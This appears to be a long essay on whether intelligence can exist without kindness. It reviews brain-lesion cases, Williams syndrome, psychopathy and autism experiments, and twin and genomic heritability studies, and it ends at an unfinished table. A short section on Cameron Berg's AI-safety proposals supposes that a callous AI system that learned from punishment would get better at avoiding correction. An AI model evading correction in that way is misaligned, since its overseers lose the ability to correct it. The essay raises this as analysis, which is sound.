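Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia can cause people who have long cared about others to stop caring. A previously devoted husband might hear that his wife is seriously ill and ask what is for dinner. The disease gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, often starting in a person's fifties or sixties. Relatives may notice a change of character years before any obvious trouble with memory.

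Doctors diagnose the disease partly from six core features, one of which is an early loss of sympathy or empathy. Patients with this symptom can still remember the past and hold a conversation after their concern for their families has largely gone. But the other features include apathy, loss of inhibition, and difficulty with planning. A man who no longer cares about his wife's illness may not care much about his own bills either, in which case his indifference to her is part of a general loss of interest. The disease also spreads, so any period in which a patient has lost his kindness but his intelligence is mostly intact is temporary.

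### Mapping lesions that preceded crime

Another approach is to look for what the injuries have in common across many cases in which brain damage changed someone's conduct. In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues found 17 published cases of people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion. No single brain region was damaged in every case.

Darby's group then used lesion network mapping, which looks for shared connections instead of a shared location. The researchers marked each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain. They then used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to measure which other regions rise and fall in activity together with the lesion site. This produced a map for each patient of the regions that the lesion had probably disconnected or disturbed. Finally, they looked for regions that appeared in all the maps but not in maps of lesions that had caused other symptoms.

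Darby and colleagues found that all 17 lesions were connected to a common network. It overlapped with regions that are active when people make moral judgements, weigh up the value of options or work out what others are thinking. They found a similar network in a further 23 cases where the link between lesion and crime was less certain. They also reported that the network did not include the regions usually associated with empathy or self-control. Their results suggest that crime after a brain injury has more to do with how people value and judge actions than with whether they share other people's feelings.

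Later work supports part of this. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* placed 25 of 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour in a group of 47 whose lesions involved the ventromedial network. All 47 had become aggressive, but the other 22 had no reported crimes. *The origins of evil* reanalysed Darby's 17 lesions with data from 143 brain-imaging experiments and found at most 29.4% overlap between the maps for different lesions, so the network may be less uniform than it first appeared.

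The method also has limits that better maps won't remove. The connections come from healthy people's brains because few of the original patients had suitable scans. Everyone in the collection had committed a crime, so the cases can't show how many people with the same lesion never commit one. Crime is also only loosely related to a lack of concern, a problem shared by the statistics on intelligence and offending.

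Damaged tissue that remains in the brain may also affect how a person behaves. Loring and Meador retell the case of K.M., who fractured his skull at 16, developed epilepsy, and became violent and fond of frightening his neighbours. When he was 27, surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes on both sides. He became pleasant and considerate, and six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 two months afterwards, though practice and a different version of the test may explain the rise. Removing malfunctioning frontal tissue can evidently restore decent behaviour, so kindness isn't simply stored in that tissue and lost with it.

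### Williams syndrome and friendliness

Williams syndrome is the usual example of the reverse pattern, in which reasoning is impaired but concern for others is intact. People with this genetic condition lack one copy of about 25 to 28 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. It affects between one in 7,500 and one in 20,000 people, according to *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*. Most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, with relatively good language but great difficulty judging shapes and space. They are also strikingly warm, and many walk up to strangers, look them in the eye and start an affectionate conversation.

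The same deletion lowers intelligence and raises sociability, which is hard to explain if warmth depends on general reasoning ability. Researchers have begun to trace the sociability to particular genes. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* found that mice missing a copy of Gtf2i, one of these genes, were unusually sociable, though a mouse's interest in other mice is very different from human warmth.

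But wanting to be near people is different from wanting them to be well. A lonely man may talk to everyone on the bus for his own sake. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* defines social motivation as the desire for interaction and the reward people get from it, and notes that this motive can be antisocial as well as prosocial. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* lists three explanations of the behaviour in Williams syndrome: a strong drive for company, a heightened emotional response to others, and a lack of social fear. Only the emotional response has much to do with kindness. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* mentions that people with the syndrome are more willing than others of their age to approach untrustworthy-looking faces, which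 would fit a lack of social fear.

The same source on reward circuitry describes people with Williams syndrome as "overly empathic", so their warmth may well include real concern. To separate concern from a desire for company or attention, researchers would need to know whether people with the syndrome help someone in distress when helping means giving those up. Despite their friendliness, they often struggle to keep up a two-way conversation and to make lasting friends, and *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* warns that apparent sociability doesn't imply social understanding.

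Williams syndrome is probably a good reverse case for sociability but only a suggestive one for kindness. It is also hard to compare with EVR, because a deletion that affects the whole brain from conception is very different from damage to a mature brain. Even without evidence from a rare syndrome, it would be very surprising if kindness required high intelligence, since many people with intellectual disabilities are plainly kind.

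### Does practical judgement need emotion?

The most serious objection to using cases like EVR's is that he wasn't capable in any relevant sense, because he passed the tests but could not run his life. If the same damage removes both concern for others and practical judgement, then perhaps the two depend on each other and nobody can be truly competent without kindness.

Damasio drew a similar conclusion about emotion in general. His *somatic marker hypothesis* holds that, when people consider an option, the brain reactivates bodily feelings that went with similar outcomes in the past. A slight sense of dread rules out bad options before deliberate calculation begins. In this account, the ventromedial cortex links what someone knows about an outcome to the feeling. Without that link, a patient can list the consequences of a choice, but none feels better or worse than another, which might be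 why EVR could take hours to choose a restaurant.

The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. In the standard version, every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry penalties. Ten cards from a $100 deck lose $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks and begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a $100 deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing from the $100 decks and do not develop this early sweating. Their bodies can still react to events as they happen. For example, the two patients injured in infancy responded normally to a sudden loud noise.

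Critics have offered a simpler explanation of the gambling results. The $100 decks look better at first because their penalties don't start for several cards, so players have to unlearn an early preference. Patients with ventromedial damage are slow to change their choices when rewards change. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that penalties appeared early, these patients did about as well as healthy people. They may therefore have done badly in the original task because they were slow to unlearn that preference, rather than because they lacked a warning feeling.

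Damasio's hypothesis also fits other results poorly. Schneider and Koenigs point out that patients with this damage are often more irritable and angry than before, and some have false memories, neither of which a missing emotional signal would explain. In some choices, less emotion may even help. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* studied 17 patients with damage in or near this area and found that their decisions showed less of the usual bias. Researchers also dispute whether the patients' understanding is intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reported problems with social knowledge itself. If that is right, some of the patients' failures would come from misunderstanding people.

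Damasio could still be right that practical competence requires emotion. EVR's life is hard to explain if feelings merely get in the way of good decisions. But the emotion in the gambling task is a fear of losing one's own money, and a person can feel that strongly without caring what happens to anyone else. EVR seems to have lost much of his ability to be moved by his own future. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which patients with the same kind of damage undervalue delayed rewards and don't imagine events as far ahead as other people do. This would explain his bankruptcy without reference to kindness.

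A more decisive case would be someone who lost all concern for others after an injury but kept managing money, work and a reputation for years. None of these patients fits that description, and neurologists might seldom meet one who did. EVR saw neurologists because his life fell apart, and a man who became cold but stayed successful would have much less reason to see a doctor.

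## Laboratory experiments: is understanding missing, or caring?

Someone who behaves callously may not realise that he is hurting anyone, or he may realise and not mind. Only the second case is an example of intelligence without kindness, because failing to understand other people is a gap in intelligence. The neurological patients were too few and too different from one another to show which case is more common. Psychologists have tested far more people with psychopathic traits, most with no known brain injury, on tasks meant to measure understanding and caring separately.

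### Reading other people's minds

Psychologists often study cognitive empathy, or something very close to it, under the name *theory of mind*. In one common test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. In another, they hear a story and say whether anyone in it made a faux pas, a remark that unintentionally hurt or embarrassed someone.

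*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests, with a correlation of −.126 and a 95% confidence interval from −.168 to −.083. The impairment in schizophrenia is about four times as large, and the one in depression about twice as large. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of people who were two standard deviations above average for psychopathy would still do better than the average person. These results don't support the fictional image of psychopaths as unusually perceptive. They also don't suggest that callous people are unable to understand other minds, and knowing that a punch hurts takes much less skill than these tests require.

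Song and colleagues also compared the results by type of test, trait and sample. In the table, a more negative number means a stronger link between psychopathic traits and worse performance.

| Comparison | Correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to infer | Thoughts, beliefs and intentions: −.146 | Feelings: −.118 |
| Test | Photographs of eyes: −.134 | All other tests: −.122 |
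| Stricter definition of theory of mind | Test meets it: −.112 | Test does not: −.135 |
| Psychopathic traits | Interpersonal and affective: −.130 | Lifestyle and antisocial: −.112 |
| Sample | Community: −.170 | Prisons and psychiatric institutions: −.107 |

Only the difference between the two groups of traits was statistically reliable. It was small, but it suggests that charm and coldness go with slightly worse understanding than impulsiveness does. Similarly, Gómez-Leal, Megías-Robles and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between psychopathic traits and ability emotional intelligence*, found that among 63 male prisoners, those who did worse on a test of emotional intelligence tended to be more callous.

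The comparison between thoughts and feelings matters more for theories of psychopathy. The psychologist James Blair has argued that psychopathic people respond poorly to other people's distress but are relatively good at inferring what others think, which would help explain how they manipulate people. But Song and colleagues found them no better at inferring thoughts than feelings, and suggest that psychopathic people may often manipulate others with shallow flattery and guesswork, without really understanding their targets.

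Lower general intelligence can't explain much of this, even though more intelligent people do better on theory-of-mind tests. If IQ correlated .3 with scores on these tests and −.07 with psychopathy, it would by itself produce a correlation of only about −.02 between psychopathy and test scores. Using the −.16 figure for coldness instead gives about −.05, still less than half of what Song and colleagues found.

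*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (Gillespie and Abu-Akel, 2025), a more recent study, found the opposite. Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 healthy adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking or feeling. People who described themselves as meaner made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into the characters' behaviour. But the participants, mostly female students, had an average meanness score of 44, and the highest score was 57. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that these scores were higher than in some other community samples, and even the similar sample they cite averaged only about 36. If high scores on this scale somehow meant low meanness, the result would reverse and agree with the meta-analysis. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

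### Taking another person's view without being asked

A man may be able to work out what someone else sees or thinks when a psychologist asks him to, but seldom bother in ordinary life. Tests that give instructions and plenty of time would miss this. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers looked for this pattern in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018). They studied 106 men from a high-security prison and rated them on Hare's checklist.

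The men did a version of the dot task. On each trial, the man saw a picture of a room with a cartoon figure, or avatar, facing one of the walls. Sometimes all the dots on the walls were in front of the avatar, and sometimes some were behind it. The man was also told whether to take his own view or the avatar's, and was given a number. He had to decide quickly whether that many dots were visible from that point of view.

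Suppose one dot is in front of the avatar and one is behind it. The man can see two dots, but the avatar could see only one. If he has to answer for himself, the correct number is two, regardless of the avatar. Most people answer more slowly here than when both dots are in front of the avatar. The usual explanation is that they have worked out the avatar's view without meaning to, and the "one" competes with their own "two". Psychologists call this delay altercentric interference and measure it as the response time when the two views differ minus the response time when they agree. Egocentric interference is the delay caused by a person's own view when he has to answer for the avatar.

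Drayton and her colleagues found that men at all levels of psychopathy could take the avatar's view on request and were about equally distracted by their own view (egocentric interference). But the higher men scored on the checklist, the less they were distracted by what the avatar could see (altercentric interference). Men with less altercentric interference also tended to have more assault charges. The researchers concluded that psychopathic people can deliberately take another person's perspective but are less inclined to do so automatically. *Thinking about Others' Minds* similarly suggests that callous boys may be able to consider other minds but do so mainly when it helps them get something.

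Researchers disagree about whether the delay involves thinking about another mind. According to *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, people also slow down when an arrow or a two-coloured block replaces the avatar, though neither has a point of view. The avatar caused the largest delay in that experiment, and only its delay was related to people's self-reported empathy. In another experiment, White participants took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one. These results suggest that people treat the avatar partly as a person, but some of the delay may come from attention drifting to the side it faces. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports evidence that people do not adopt the avatar's view automatically.

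If the delay reflects only attention, the psychopathic prisoners may just have been good at ignoring irrelevant information. That would fit earlier research, in which psychopathic people were slow to notice information unrelated to their current goal. It fits less well with the finding that they couldn't ignore their own view when it was irrelevant, although one's own view is presumably harder to ignore than a cartoon's.

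Even if Drayton and colleagues are right about automatic perspective-taking, its absence may result from not caring. Most children want to please other people and dislike upsetting them, which gives them reason to keep track of what others see and feel. After years of this, they might do it out of habit. A child who didn't care about other people would get less practice, and as an adult might have the ability without the habit.

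### Watching someone in pain

In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues found a similar gap between what psychopathic people do by default and what they do on request. They scanned the brains of men with psychopathy and a comparison group while they watched short films of hands touching, some of which showed one person hurting another. According to *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, the men with psychopathy had less activity than the others in brain areas related to empathy when they simply watched, but the difference became smaller when the researchers asked them to empathise with a person in the film.

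The difference became smaller but didn't disappear, and more activity in these areas doesn't prove that someone feels anything like sympathy. The request may also have made the men pay closer attention to films that had bored them before. The result therefore doesn't establish that psychopathic people have normal empathy that they can turn off.

Other experiments suggest that asking people to imagine someone's pain isn't always enough. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on Hare's checklist. The men looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined someone else, men with stronger interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, two areas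 involved in fear and in the unpleasantness of pain. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* found a similar pattern in 100 female students by recording electrical activity from the scalp. More callous students reacted less to pictures of injuries when they imagined another person in them, but not when they imagined themselves.

These experiments are consistent with each other if instruction strengthens callous people's reactions somewhat, but not to a normal level. The result from the students is evidence against the idea that callous people are just emotionally flat, because the callous students could respond to an imagined injury when it was their own.

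In some experiments, callous people understand a situation as well as other people do, but their brains respond differently. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes one in which teenagers with conduct problems and callous traits looked at cartoons and judged what a character would feel. Their amygdala responses were weaker than normal. The researchers measured the response over the whole trial, so it may have been weaker because the teenagers were less moved when they first saw the cartoon, rather than because they had trouble judging the character's feelings. That explanation would be more relevant here because it separates feeling from understanding. None of these experiments tested whether people with stronger responses would help anyone.

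### Learning from punishment

Psychopathic people may also differ from others in how they learn. In 2004, Blair and colleagues tested this with a game in which eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each. Whenever a number appeared, the player could press the space bar or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 2,000, 1,400, 700 or 1 point, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Players had to find out by pressing which numbers won and which lost.

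Players could fail to press for a winning number (an omission error) or press for a losing one (a passive avoidance error). Psychopathic players made about as many omission errors as the others, and both groups made fewer when the prize was larger. But psychopathic players pressed for losing numbers much more often. Unlike the others, they did not learn to avoid large losses better than small ones.

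A standard model of learning helps to show what might have gone wrong. The player has an estimate V of what pressing for a number is worth, and after each result r the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a player is curious about an unfamiliar number and starts with an estimate of +200 points. With a learning rate of .3, a single loss of 700 lowers the estimate to −70, and the player stops pressing. With a learning rate of .03, the estimate stays above zero until the ninth loss. Since each number appears only ten times, this player would hardly seem to learn.

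But a player who only learned slowly should still have learned to avoid big losses sooner than small ones. At the same low learning rate, four losses of 2,000 are enough to push the estimate below zero. The psychopathic players showed no such improvement, so they seem to have been insensitive to the size of a loss as well as slow to learn from it. Alternatively, they may not have been trying very hard to win points. An easily bored player might press the bar to see what happens, which would look the same in the results as a failure to learn.

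Poor learning from punishment could help explain why some children never come to care about hurting others. Most toddlers hit people, and most dislike it when another child cries or refuses to play with them afterwards. According to Blair, a child who isn't troubled by the crying doesn't learn to connect hitting with distress. If that child also learns little from scolding, adults have few ways left to discourage him. This is one reason some therapists rely more on reward.

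It also makes psychopathic people worse examples of intelligence without kindness. The players did badly in this game even though it affected nobody else's welfare, much as Cleckley's patients kept spoiling their own lives.

### Callous boys and autistic boys

Autistic people are the obvious group to test for the reverse pattern, because many of them find it hard to work out what others are thinking but may care as much as anyone. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with conduct problems and callous traits, 23 with conduct problems but not callous traits, 21 with autism, and 31 with none of these.

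To measure caring, the researchers described situations in which the boy attacked another boy and asked how much he would care about the results. When the attack was meant to get something, callous boys said they would care less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the comparison boys', and they expected to feel worse about their own behaviour than the callous boys did. The questions stated the victim's feelings outright, so boys who had trouble guessing them were at no disadvantage. Boys with conduct problems but no callous traits also answered much like the comparison boys, which suggests that conduct problems alone do not explain the callous boys' indifference.

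The results for understanding were roughly the reverse. In one test, a boy in a story hides chocolate while a girl secretly watches him through a window. To pass, the boys being tested had to explain where he *thinks* she will look. Every callous boy got the maximum of 14 points, and the autistic boys averaged 13.2. In the other test, the boys watched cartoon triangles that seemed to trick or coax each other and described what was happening. The autistic boys saw less intention in the triangles' movements than the comparison boys did.

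These results are weaker evidence of a double dissociation between caring and mind-reading than they appear. Nearly everyone did well on the chocolate test, so it could not have revealed a mild difficulty in the callous boys. The triangles were harder, and the callous boys scored 12.3 for recognising intention, between the autistic boys' 11.2 and the comparison boys' 13.8. The difference between the callous and comparison boys, about 0.6 standard deviations, was not statistically significant, but with groups this small the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The measures of caring also relied on the boys' own reports, and a tough boy may not want to admit that he would feel sorry for someone.

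Two other studies support the separation, however. In *Dissecting empathy*, 110 adults from the general population completed questionnaires about psychopathic and autistic traits. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarises the results as showing that people with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective, while people with more autistic traits had the opposite pattern. Jones and colleagues also mention earlier research on autistic children. Those who also had psychopathic tendencies had difficulty with both caring and perspective-taking, while the others had difficulty only with perspective-taking. If one problem led to the other, it would be hard to explain why so many children have only one.

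Brain scans distinguish psychopathy from autism less clearly. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 prisoners with marked psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 others while they saw faces or heard laughter and crying. The prisoners and the autistic men differed from the others in some of the same ways, but the differences were larger and more general in the prisoners.

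The comparison with autism is good evidence that a person can care about others without being skilled at reading them, which is the half of the double dissociation that the evidence from Williams syndrome left uncertain. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because reading other people is only one intellectual skill and the autistic boys' average IQ was 94.

### Berg's two faults

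Cameron Berg, who writes about AI safety, has argued that these experiments reveal two faults that an artificial system could share. The first, seen in the dot task, is a lack of automatic theory of mind. Berg thinks this explains much of the emotional detachment in psychopathy, because someone who can choose when to think about other people's feelings can ignore them whenever they are inconvenient. The second, seen in the numbers game, is an inability to learn from punishment, which he thinks explains much of the impulsive and antisocial behavior.

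Berg recommends training AI systems to predict how each possible action would affect people, and designing them so that they must consider the prediction before they act. He also recommends checking that they learn equally well from punishment and reward.

The laboratory evidence for the first fault is suggestive. It includes the dot task with prisoners and a study by Bresin, Boyd and colleagues, who tested 80 students for a self-centred way of perceiving things without asking them directly about themselves. This tendency appeared in students high in the detached kind of psychopathy but not in those low in it. But Song and colleagues found that psychopathic traits also went with slightly worse results when people were deliberately trying to understand someone, so the problem can't be entirely one of habit.

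A bigger difficulty is that predicting someone's pain is different from minding it. Berg's design would avoid this because it also requires the system to give the predicted effects on people the right weight in its decisions. But a system that did this for people's own sake would already be kind. Automatic prediction would stop a system from overlooking people, but if the system had no concern for them, it would only have better information.

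Berg's second fault may belong with the other half of psychopathy, the interpersonal and affective traits. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) combined studies of how male offenders respond to threats. Men with more of these traits responded less (r = −.22), while the correlation for lifestyle and antisocial traits was practically zero. Responding to a threat differs from learning from a loss, but if both reflect how unpleasant a person finds bad outcomes, weak responses to losses should also go with coldness more than with rule-breaking.

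It is also unclear what the second fault would be in a machine. In most reinforcement learning, a loss is just a negative number in the same reward signal, so the system has no separate machinery for punishment that could fail. Berg recognises this, and thinks the distinction may become more important as systems learn over longer periods and pursue several goals at once. Even then, fixing the fault wouldn't make anyone kinder. A callous man who learned quickly from punishment would be better at avoiding prison, just as a callous machine would be better at avoiding correction. Either would be closer to the successful cold planner who was missing from the case reports.

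### Does psychopathy pick out anything real?

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, thinks "psychopathy" probably doesn't refer to anything real, although all this research assumes it does. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes his claim that people with the diagnosis are "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls" in empathy experiments. Larsen says much the same about their emotional reactions, as measured by sweating, heart rate or brain activity. He also objects to treating the serial killer Ted Bundy as an otherwise normal man who felt no guilt, because Bundy had delusions, violent sexual urges and problems with drink or drugs.

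Individual studies often support Larsen. For example, Dolan and Fullam compared 89 men with antisocial personality disorder, some of them psychopathic, to 20 other men. They found no significant differences on basic theory-of-mind tests, although the antisocial men did worse on some subtler ones. Researchers also don't agree on a single definition of psychopathy, which makes it easier to believe that it isn't a single condition.

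But a study that finds no significant difference may just have been too small to detect one. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their collection had about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation as small as −.126. A study needs about 388 participants for an 80% chance, and Dolan and Fullam had 109. When Song and colleagues pooled the studies, they did find a difference. The pooled results on threat likewise count against Larsen's claim about emotional reactions.

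This reply is a good answer to Larsen's claim that there is no difference, but the differences it cites are small. A correlation of −.126 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in test scores, and one of −.22 for about 5%. These differences are far smaller than those between people who have a disease and people who don't. In the research on threat, the total checklist score had a correlation of only −.05, although the interpersonal and affective traits had a clear one. Researchers who divided the men into psychopaths and non-psychopaths by total score could have missed the latter correlation entirely. Larsen's claim may therefore hold for the diagnosis but not for the traits that make it up.

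A trait can be real without sorting people into natural groups. High blood pressure has no sharp boundary, and doctors have moved the cut-off several times, but a very high reading still matters. Callousness may be similar. If so, researchers would do better to measure it directly instead of asking who is a psychopath.

If Larsen is right about the diagnosis, the results that depend on total checklist scores are the most vulnerable. In the dot task, for example, the shrinking interference could reflect impulsiveness, criminal history or something else that raises the total. The comparison with autistic boys and the students' weaker reactions to other people's injuries would be less affected. Jones and colleagues selected their callous group with a separate measure of callous traits, and the student study measured callousness rather than the whole syndrome.

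If he is right about everything, including normal emotional reactions, we would no longer have much reason to think that callous people lack some identifiable part of the mind. Their cruelty might come from resentment, addiction, bad company or a habit of putting themselves first, and some might be capable of kindness but seldom act on it. Cooperman finds this possibility more disturbing than the standard account, because it describes people who know exactly what their victims are feeling "and still do not care". Their existence would make it even harder to believe that understanding someone's pain is enough to make a person care about it.

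## Twin and genomic studies: how far genes account for differences in empathy

Genes may help make people callous, whether those people feel less than others or simply don't mind. Twin and DNA studies can test this, and can also test whether the same genetic differences go along with differences in intelligence. If they mostly don't, the genetic causes of kindness and intelligence are largely different, which is one thing people may mean when they call the two separable.

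### How the twin method works

Identical twins have almost the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other in empathy more than fraternal twins do, genes are the most likely reason.

The method divides the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, h², is the share that goes along with genetic differences. Shared environment, c², is the share due to anything that makes children in the same family more alike. The remainder, e², covers experiences that affect the two twins differently, and it also includes errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of h² and c² in common, while fraternal twins have all of c² but only half of h². The expected correlations for identical (monozygotic, MZ) and fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins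 are therefore:

rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half the heritability, which gives:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the correlation for empathy is .50 in identical twins and .26 in fraternal twins. Heritability is 2 × (.50 − .26), or 48%. Shared environment accounts for (2 × .26) − .50, or 2%, and individual experience and measurement error account for the remaining 50%.

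In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of their twins' empathy had correlations of .75 for identical twins and .42 for fraternal twins. The formulas give 66% for heritability, 9% for shared environment and 25% for the rest. The researchers' statistical model gave 59%, 15% and 27%, but the margin of error for heritability ran from 39% to 79%. For the same parents' ratings of helpful behaviour, the correlations were .37 and .08, and the formulas put shared environment at −21%, which is impossible. A small sample can produce such a result by chance. It can also occur when parents exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins, or when the effects of genes don't simply add up.

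The formulas also assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that matter for the trait. If parents treat identical twins more similarly, and this makes them similarly kind, the method wrongly attributes the resemblance to genes. "Shared environment" covers only influences that make twins more alike, so a divorce that makes one child more considerate and the other more bitter counts as individual experience, even though both children went through it.

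### Feeling and understanding

Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, combined the twin studies and analyzed affective and cognitive empathy separately. Heritability was 48.3% for affective empathy (confidence interval 41.3% to 50.6%) and 26.9% for cognitive empathy (18.1% to 35.8%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*, estimated the heritability of empathy as a whole at 35% and found almost no influence from shared environment.

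Abramson and colleagues did find some influence from shared environment, about 12%, when researchers measured cognitive empathy with performance tests. For example, families may differ in how much they talk about feelings, and children may learn to recognise feelings from such talk. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins recognised emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests no heritability. But only 59 of the pairs were identical, so the margin of error on heritability must have been roughly 50 percentage points either way. An earlier study of ten-year-olds found this kind of skill to be substantially heritable.

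These results fit the laboratory evidence that understanding people and being moved by them are partly different capacities. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because two traits can differ in heritability even if the same genes affect both. For example, if the test for one trait is less accurate, the extra error counts as part of e² and lowers that trait's estimated heritability.

Affective empathy also differs from kindness. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* followed twins from 14 to 36 months of age. More empathic toddlers tended to be more helpful, but this link was mainly due to the environment. So at that age, genes may have more influence on whether a child feels something when another child cries than on whether that feeling leads the child to help.

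In the same toddlers, genetic effects on empathy grew with age and the effects of shared environment shrank. Heritability can also differ between groups of people. *Adult empathy*, a study of adult twins, found that genes seemed to matter for women's empathy but not men's, although the difference was not statistically significant. A single figure such as 48% is therefore an average over ages, samples and measures.

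### Callous seven-year-olds

Most of these studies concern ordinary variation among people who care about others to some extent. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and her colleagues looked at children near the callous end. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins for callous-unemotional traits and for antisocial behaviour at the end of the children's first school year. The researchers classed children as extreme if they scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about one child in ten.

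The ordinary twin correlations describe differences across the whole range, so the researchers used a method called DeFries–Fulker analysis to study the extreme children. It starts with the extreme children and asks how far their twins fall back towards the average. Set the average child at 0 and the average extreme child at 1. Suppose that the identical twins of extreme children average .70 and the fraternal twins .37. Doubling the difference, as before, gives .66, so genetic differences would account for about 66% of the gap between the extreme group and everyone else. (I.e. the figure is about the gap between groups, and not about how any one child became callous.)

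Those numbers are invented, but the real estimate was almost the same. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists the heritability of extreme callous-unemotional traits as 67%. Viding and colleagues then divided the children with extreme antisocial behaviour into those who were also extremely callous and those who were not. Heritability of the antisocial behaviour was 81% in the callous group, with no sign of shared environmental influence. In the other group it was 30%, and shared environment had a moderate influence.

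This contrast suggests that children behave badly for at least two reasons. Some may do so mainly because they don't care whom they hurt, a tendency that genes strongly influence, while others may be reacting to a chaotic home or copying their friends. But each group had fewer than 200 pairs of twins, and the confidence intervals for the 81% and 30% estimates overlapped, so the true difference could be much smaller.

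The ratings could also have inflated the heritability estimate, because a teacher with both identical twins in class may mix them up or think of them as a pair, and so give them similar scores. Mistakes about which twins were identical are less of a worry. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, which used the same sample, reports that a questionnaire classified the twins with 95% accuracy and that DNA tests later confirmed the result for three-quarters of them. Any remaining mistakes would have reduced the measured difference between identical and fraternal pairs, and so lowered the estimate.

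Later studies mostly find that callousness is heritable, but their estimates differ. Reviews cited in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* put heritability in children and young people between 36% and 78%. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found 52 twin studies of psychopathic traits, which drew on only 16 separate samples. In general, genes and individual experience accounted for the differences between people, and shared environment did not. Studies of young children are less consistent.

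Heritable traits can still change. Height is highly heritable, but average height has risen greatly in many countries within a few generations because of better food and health. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, point out that psychopathic features are not fixed during childhood, and they prefer to speak of a child's risk of psychopathy rather than call the child a psychopath.

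A callous child who behaves well would be the closest equivalent here to a capable person without kindness. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* reports that some children are callous without having clinical levels of conduct problems. However, most of them have milder conduct problems or develop them later, and they are often hyperactive and get on badly with other children, so even they are rarely both callous and successful.

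### Estimates from measured DNA

Twin studies infer genetic influence from family resemblance, while genome-wide association studies examine DNA directly, testing millions of small genetic differences in unrelated people. In *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018) used data from 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe who had filled in the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire with 40 scored questions about cognitive and affective empathy.

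No single genetic variant passed the usual statistical test. The strongest candidates each explained at most 0.016% of the variation in empathy, after a correction for the way such searches exaggerate their best results. So there is no "empathy gene" in any ordinary sense. According to Viding and McCrory, no one had found genes for psychopathy by 2017 either.

The researchers could still estimate the combined effect of all the variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant's link with empathy also reflects the effects of the variants usually inherited with it. If thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, those usually inherited with many others should on average have stronger links with empathy. The researchers estimated heritability from how steeply the strength of a variant's link rises with the number of variants usually inherited with it. The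 estimate was 11%, about a third of what twin studies suggest.

The same gap appears in two other large studies. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of cognitive empathy* (Warrier, Grasby and colleagues, 2017) used the scores of 89,553 people on the test with photographs of eyes. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues, 2022) combined data on aggression, delinquency and symptoms of conduct disorder from 85,359 people.

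| Trait | Heritability from twins | Heritability from measured DNA |
|---|---|---|
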